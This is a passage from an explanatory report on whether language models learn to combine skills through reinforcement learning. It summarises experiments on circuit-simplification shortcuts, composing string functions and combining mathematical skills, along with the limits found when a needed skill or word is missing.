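The model never reliably learned the shortcuts when its original training contained few runs of consecutive reductions. Adding more reductions without the long runs did not help, so the model needed training on the steps in sequence as well as individually.

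A similar experiment with Qwen3-4B used logic circuits. The model first learned to remove one component at a time and then had to simplify circuits too large for that method. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 such circuits within 16 attempts, using at least one valid shortcut every time. One shortcut removes a part of the circuit that is always false. The training had never demonstrated or required it, but the model applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits. This is weaker evidence than the letter experiment because Qwen's pretraining probably included some logic. The team gave the components meaningless names to make that knowledge harder to apply.

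In other experiments, models learned new combinations of skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that change a string of text, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply them one after another. The model succeeded with combinations it had not practised, including longer ones. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models combined numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed every training problem that needed a certain pattern, such as dividing one number by another and adding a third, and the models still learned to use it.

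But models that have learned separate skills can't always combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills. They often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed to generalise to problems that needed both. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped models progress from combining two problems to solving chains of three to five, but it brought no improvement unless the earlier training had included some two-problem examples. This conflicts with the results of Yuan and colleagues but fits the finding of Abdulsalam and colleagues that models need some practice with steps in sequence.

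These experiments are more relevant to current models than to PaLM because they gave models repeated practice at reaching a goal, whereas Google described PaLM's training as sentence completion. Yuan and colleagues found that training a model to predict the next token on the same data did not produce the new combinations. A large enough model might still translate by combining its abilities to read Bengali and write English, but these experiments did not test that.

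A model also can't make up for a missing skill or word by combining the skills it has. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), practice with basic operations on data structures helped little on a harder task that required an operation the model had not practised. The limit is even clearer with vocabulary, since a model can't derive "sor", the Kalamang word for "fish", by combining English skills. The word has to be in the prompt or the training data.
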